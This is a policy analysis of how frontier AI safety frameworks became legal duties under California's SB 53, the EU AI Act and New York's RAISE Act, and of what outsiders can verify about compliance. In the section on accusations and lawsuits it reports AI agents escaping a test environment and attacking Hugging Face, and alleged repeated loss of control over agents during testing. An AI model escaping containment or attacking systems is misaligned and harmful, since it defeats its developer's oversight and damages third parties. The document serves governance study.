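Outsiders can see a revised promise or a late report, but they rarely hear about a launch that a company stopped. Suppose one company plans ten models and stops two because of its framework, while another plans eight and ignores its framework. Both release eight, and their records look the same to outsiders.

A company also controls what outsiders know about its plans. Anthropic says it had meant to start training in November, but no outsider could have confirmed that the run would otherwise have been ready. Projects slip for many reasons, and a company can describe an ordinary delay as caution. There is no particular evidence that Anthropic did this.

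A developer that cancelled a launch for safety reasons would have some incentive to announce it, because doing so would impress regulators and potential employees. The lack of such announcements is therefore evidence that cancellations are rare, but it is weak evidence because an announcement could also alarm investors and reveal to rivals what the model can do. Most of a framework's effects may also be smaller than a cancellation, such as an extra fortnight of testing before an unannounced launch date.

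A company can follow its safety framework for both safety and commercial reasons. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. If a company follows its framework because that helps it hire people, the framework has still affected its conduct, but the company may stop following it when other things matter more to recruits.

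In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes faces circumstances that leave it little choice in ways that aren't obvious. That seems fair, but it doesn't let an outsider tell which of these applies to a particular decision.

Better access could help. Anthropic's 2026 policy calls for a third party to review, about once a year, whether the company followed the main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Amodei says the company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees. They might learn that someone wanted to stop a launch and lost the argument. The public would benefit only if Anthropic let them publish what they learned.

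## What changed when frontier safety frameworks became a legal duty

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers up to $1 million for violating their own safety frameworks. The five leading American developers had all published frameworks before the law passed, so it could do little to increase adoption. It could still affect what the frameworks contain and whether companies follow them.

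### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

The company has to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

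The framework must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, and the risks of models the company uses only internally. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. It still sets its own thresholds and decides what to do when a model reaches one. The list has no equivalent of the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are intolerable.

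SB 53 addresses late safety reports, such as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A large developer must now publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. Google might still have been able to argue that this deadline didn't apply to the model's first release, which it called experimental, because the law's definition of deployment excludes sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it.

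A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Stelling and colleagues had complained that without such explanations, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened promise.

No official has to approve a framework, and nobody has to audit whether the company follows it. The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its own models internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the attorney general, the only person who can sue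 for the penalty.

Late amendments reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Even for the smallest company that the law's main duties cover, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The amendments also made the assessments of internal use confidential. The public can't read them, but companies may describe risks more frankly because they have less reason to fear press coverage.

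### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue for providers. According to Stelling and colleagues, a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

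Under the EU AI Act, the developer still writes its own safety framework, but it has less freedom over the contents than in California, and a regulator receives it. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, the duties began in August 2025 and the power to fine began a year later, so by December 2026 companies had faced possible fines for only about four months.

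### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law was originally stricter than California's, but an amendment brought it closer. The governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers still write and publish their own safety protocols. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

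The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), or $365,000 a year, which a frontier developer could easily pay. The state will also publish a list of the developers that have filed, which may put more pressure on a famous company than the fine does.

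| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Frontier model and $500 million revenue |
| Who writes the standard | Developer, on ten set topics | Developer, to the Code's criteria | Developer |
| Who checks | Attorney general, if something looks wrong | AI Office | State office and attorney general |
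| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | In force; fines possible since August | Starts in January 2027 |

### Federal pre-emption

A federal law could override the state laws, and under its own terms SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's governor signed the act shortly after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, replacing the patchwork of state laws with a federal law is a stated goal of the US government.

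However, an executive order can't repeal a state law. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still treated SB 53 as a law that California was implementing. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Who had a framework before and after

| Developers | Before SB 53 passed in September 2025 | By June 2026 |
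|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Published framework | Fuller framework |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver | Published framework | Still listed by METR in December 2025 |
| Mistral | None | No full framework published |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | None | No full framework published |

The Future of Life Institute reports that the five companies in the first row published and updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

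Before any of these laws applied, the five American companies had frameworks and the three Chinese companies didn't, so comparing the two groups doesn't show what effect the laws had. Studies of Responsible Care had the same selection problem. The American companies had also been revising their frameworks regularly without a law, so some of the updates would have happened anyway.

Smaller companies that already had a framework, such as Magic, would make a better comparison group because they are probably below California's revenue threshold. If their frameworks stayed the same while large developers' frameworks grew, the laws would be a likely cause of the growth. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

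The Chinese companies are also regulated. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese rules rather than the companies' own efforts.

SB 53 may cover them too, since its definition of a developer doesn't mention where the company is based. Alibaba has more than enough revenue, so whether the law covers it could depend on how much computing power it used for training, which outsiders usually can't find out. New York City's law on hiring tools has the same weakness. But from 2027, a California state department must review SB 53's definitions each year and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

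### Mistral

Mistral looks like the clearest case of the European law failing. It is the leading European developer and signed the Code in 2025, yet the Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine companies and called on it to publish a full safety framework.

The Code, however, requires a signatory to give its framework to the AI Office, not to publish the whole document, so Mistral could have submitted one that the public has never seen. It could have said so in the institute's questionnaire, but it was one of four companies that didn't answer. Or it may have told the regulator that its models don't pose systemic risk, or it may not have done the work.

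The institute's finding therefore shows that the European law hasn't made Mistral open with the public, but not whether Mistral has broken the law. The weaker Californian law is more useful to outsiders in this respect because it requires publication.

### What else changed at the same time

The laws came amid several other changes, any of which could have led companies to rewrite their frameworks. SB 53 passed less than two months after the European duties began, so a company that changed its framework in response to a law may have been responding to the European one. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025 but still expanded its framework, which suggests that signing wasn't the only reason companies changed their frameworks.

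The models also became more dangerous. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws by itself, and a company with a model like that has its own reasons to write more about testing and safeguards. News of a likely Federal Trade Commission investigation into OpenAI and other developers added to the pressure in the autumn of 2026. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports this news and says that companies were by then starting to adopt a new self-regulatory safety framework laid out by President Trump. The federal framework was voluntary, even though three states were turning earlier voluntary promises into law.

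### Accusations and lawsuits

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under the law. It claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was the company's first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". Disputes like this are hard to settle from outside, because OpenAI's framework calls for adequate safeguards at that level and OpenAI judges what is adequate.

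A much more serious case followed in July. Hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only days later, when Hugging Face told the company.

The state said that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's categories of critical incident require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The late amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, so near misses, which the aviation system was set up to collect, became less likely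 to count.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill. Even OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*). He said his office was also looking "very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). He sued OpenAI on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

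The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to comply with its own internal policies. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on these allegations.

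The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Those two laws are far older than any AI safety framework. If the state wins on its claim that OpenAI misled people, it will have shown that a company could be held liable over its safety promises even before a law specifically required it to keep them.

Four campaign groups used a similar legal approach a few days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. The groups couldn't have sued for SB 53's penalty because only the attorney general can seek it.

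California doesn't seem to have collected any penalty under SB 53 so far. Nobody seems to have published an independent check of whether a developer followed its framework for a particular model, either. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, but it doesn't require them to use any.

### Voluntary frameworks as drafts for law

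On a favourable reading, the voluntary frameworks succeeded by giving legislators a model to copy. SB 53's findings say that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. CSIS found that the strictest American proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. New York's legislators then borrowed from California's law. The passage on aims in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a sentence about developers "taking due care" that is almost identical to one in SB 53.

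The history of SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, also supports this reading. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, when only a handful of companies had published frameworks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics objected to its new liability for harms, its requirement that developers be able to shut models down, and its identity checks on cloud customers. SB 53 replaced this approach with requirements whose details companies can fill in as they establish good practice. A law requiring something the leading companies already had was easier to pass.

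That also weakens the argument, because legislators copied the headings of the frameworks but not the strongest promise in the Seoul commitments, which was not to develop or deploy a model if its risks couldn't be kept below the agreed thresholds. Edelman found something similar in employment law, where courts came to accept the procedures that employers had designed for themselves. Without the voluntary frameworks, California might have passed a tougher law, but given the veto of SB 1047, it is at least as likely that it would have passed none.

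### The incentive to promise vaguely

The opposing view is that fining a company for breaking a promise it wrote itself encourages it to promise less. A company whose framework says it "will pause" training if its safeguards fail would break the law by continuing. It therefore has a reason to write that it "may consider" pausing, because it could then continue legally after only brief consideration. Stelling and colleagues found this kind of noncommittal wording in most frameworks, and they note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53.

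The small size of the fine weakens this argument. If a company thinks it has a 10% chance of breaking a firm promise, and the state would then have a 50% chance of winning the full $1 million, the promise costs it $50,000 in expected fines. A frontier developer wouldn't rewrite its main safety document to save that much. Its lawyers might worry more about a case like the one against OpenAI, in which a broken policy becomes evidence for much larger claims, but that risk exists without SB 53.

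The changes in the frameworks' wording since the laws passed partly support both sides. The frameworks have become broader. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. Manipulation is one of the risks that the European Code tells signatories to assess, and internal use is one of SB 53's ten topics. These additions are consistent with companies consulting the legal texts as they wrote, though they may also have thought these risks were growing.

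The same frameworks have become less firm about stopping, but most of this change came too early for SB 53 to have caused it. In February 2025, Google DeepMind made some of its safeguards depend on what rivals do, and OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April. Governor Newsom didn't sign SB 53 until September. Vague wording was also common before companies could be fined for breaking their frameworks.

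Anthropic's revision fits the critics' view better. The company replaced its promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after it became liable for breaking its own framework. Anthropic gave other reasons, mainly its rivals' conduct, and those could explain the change on their own. But a company that weakened a promise for fear of a fine would be unlikely to announce it, so the absence of that reason from Anthropic's explanation is only weak evidence that it played no part.

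The laws probably widened the frameworks more than they weakened them. They do give developers an incentive to be vague, but competition between developers seems to have been a stronger reason to avoid firm promises. A better test would be to score the old and new versions of every framework on SaferAI's 65 criteria and see whether commitments lost more firmness at companies that can be fined than at those that can't.

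California could also reduce the incentive by deciding how specific a framework has to be. The law lets the state penalise a company for publishing a document that doesn't comply, and Ziosi lists the required level of detail among the choices the state faces in implementing the law. If a framework with no measurable thresholds counted as a violation, a company would no longer be safer leaving them out.
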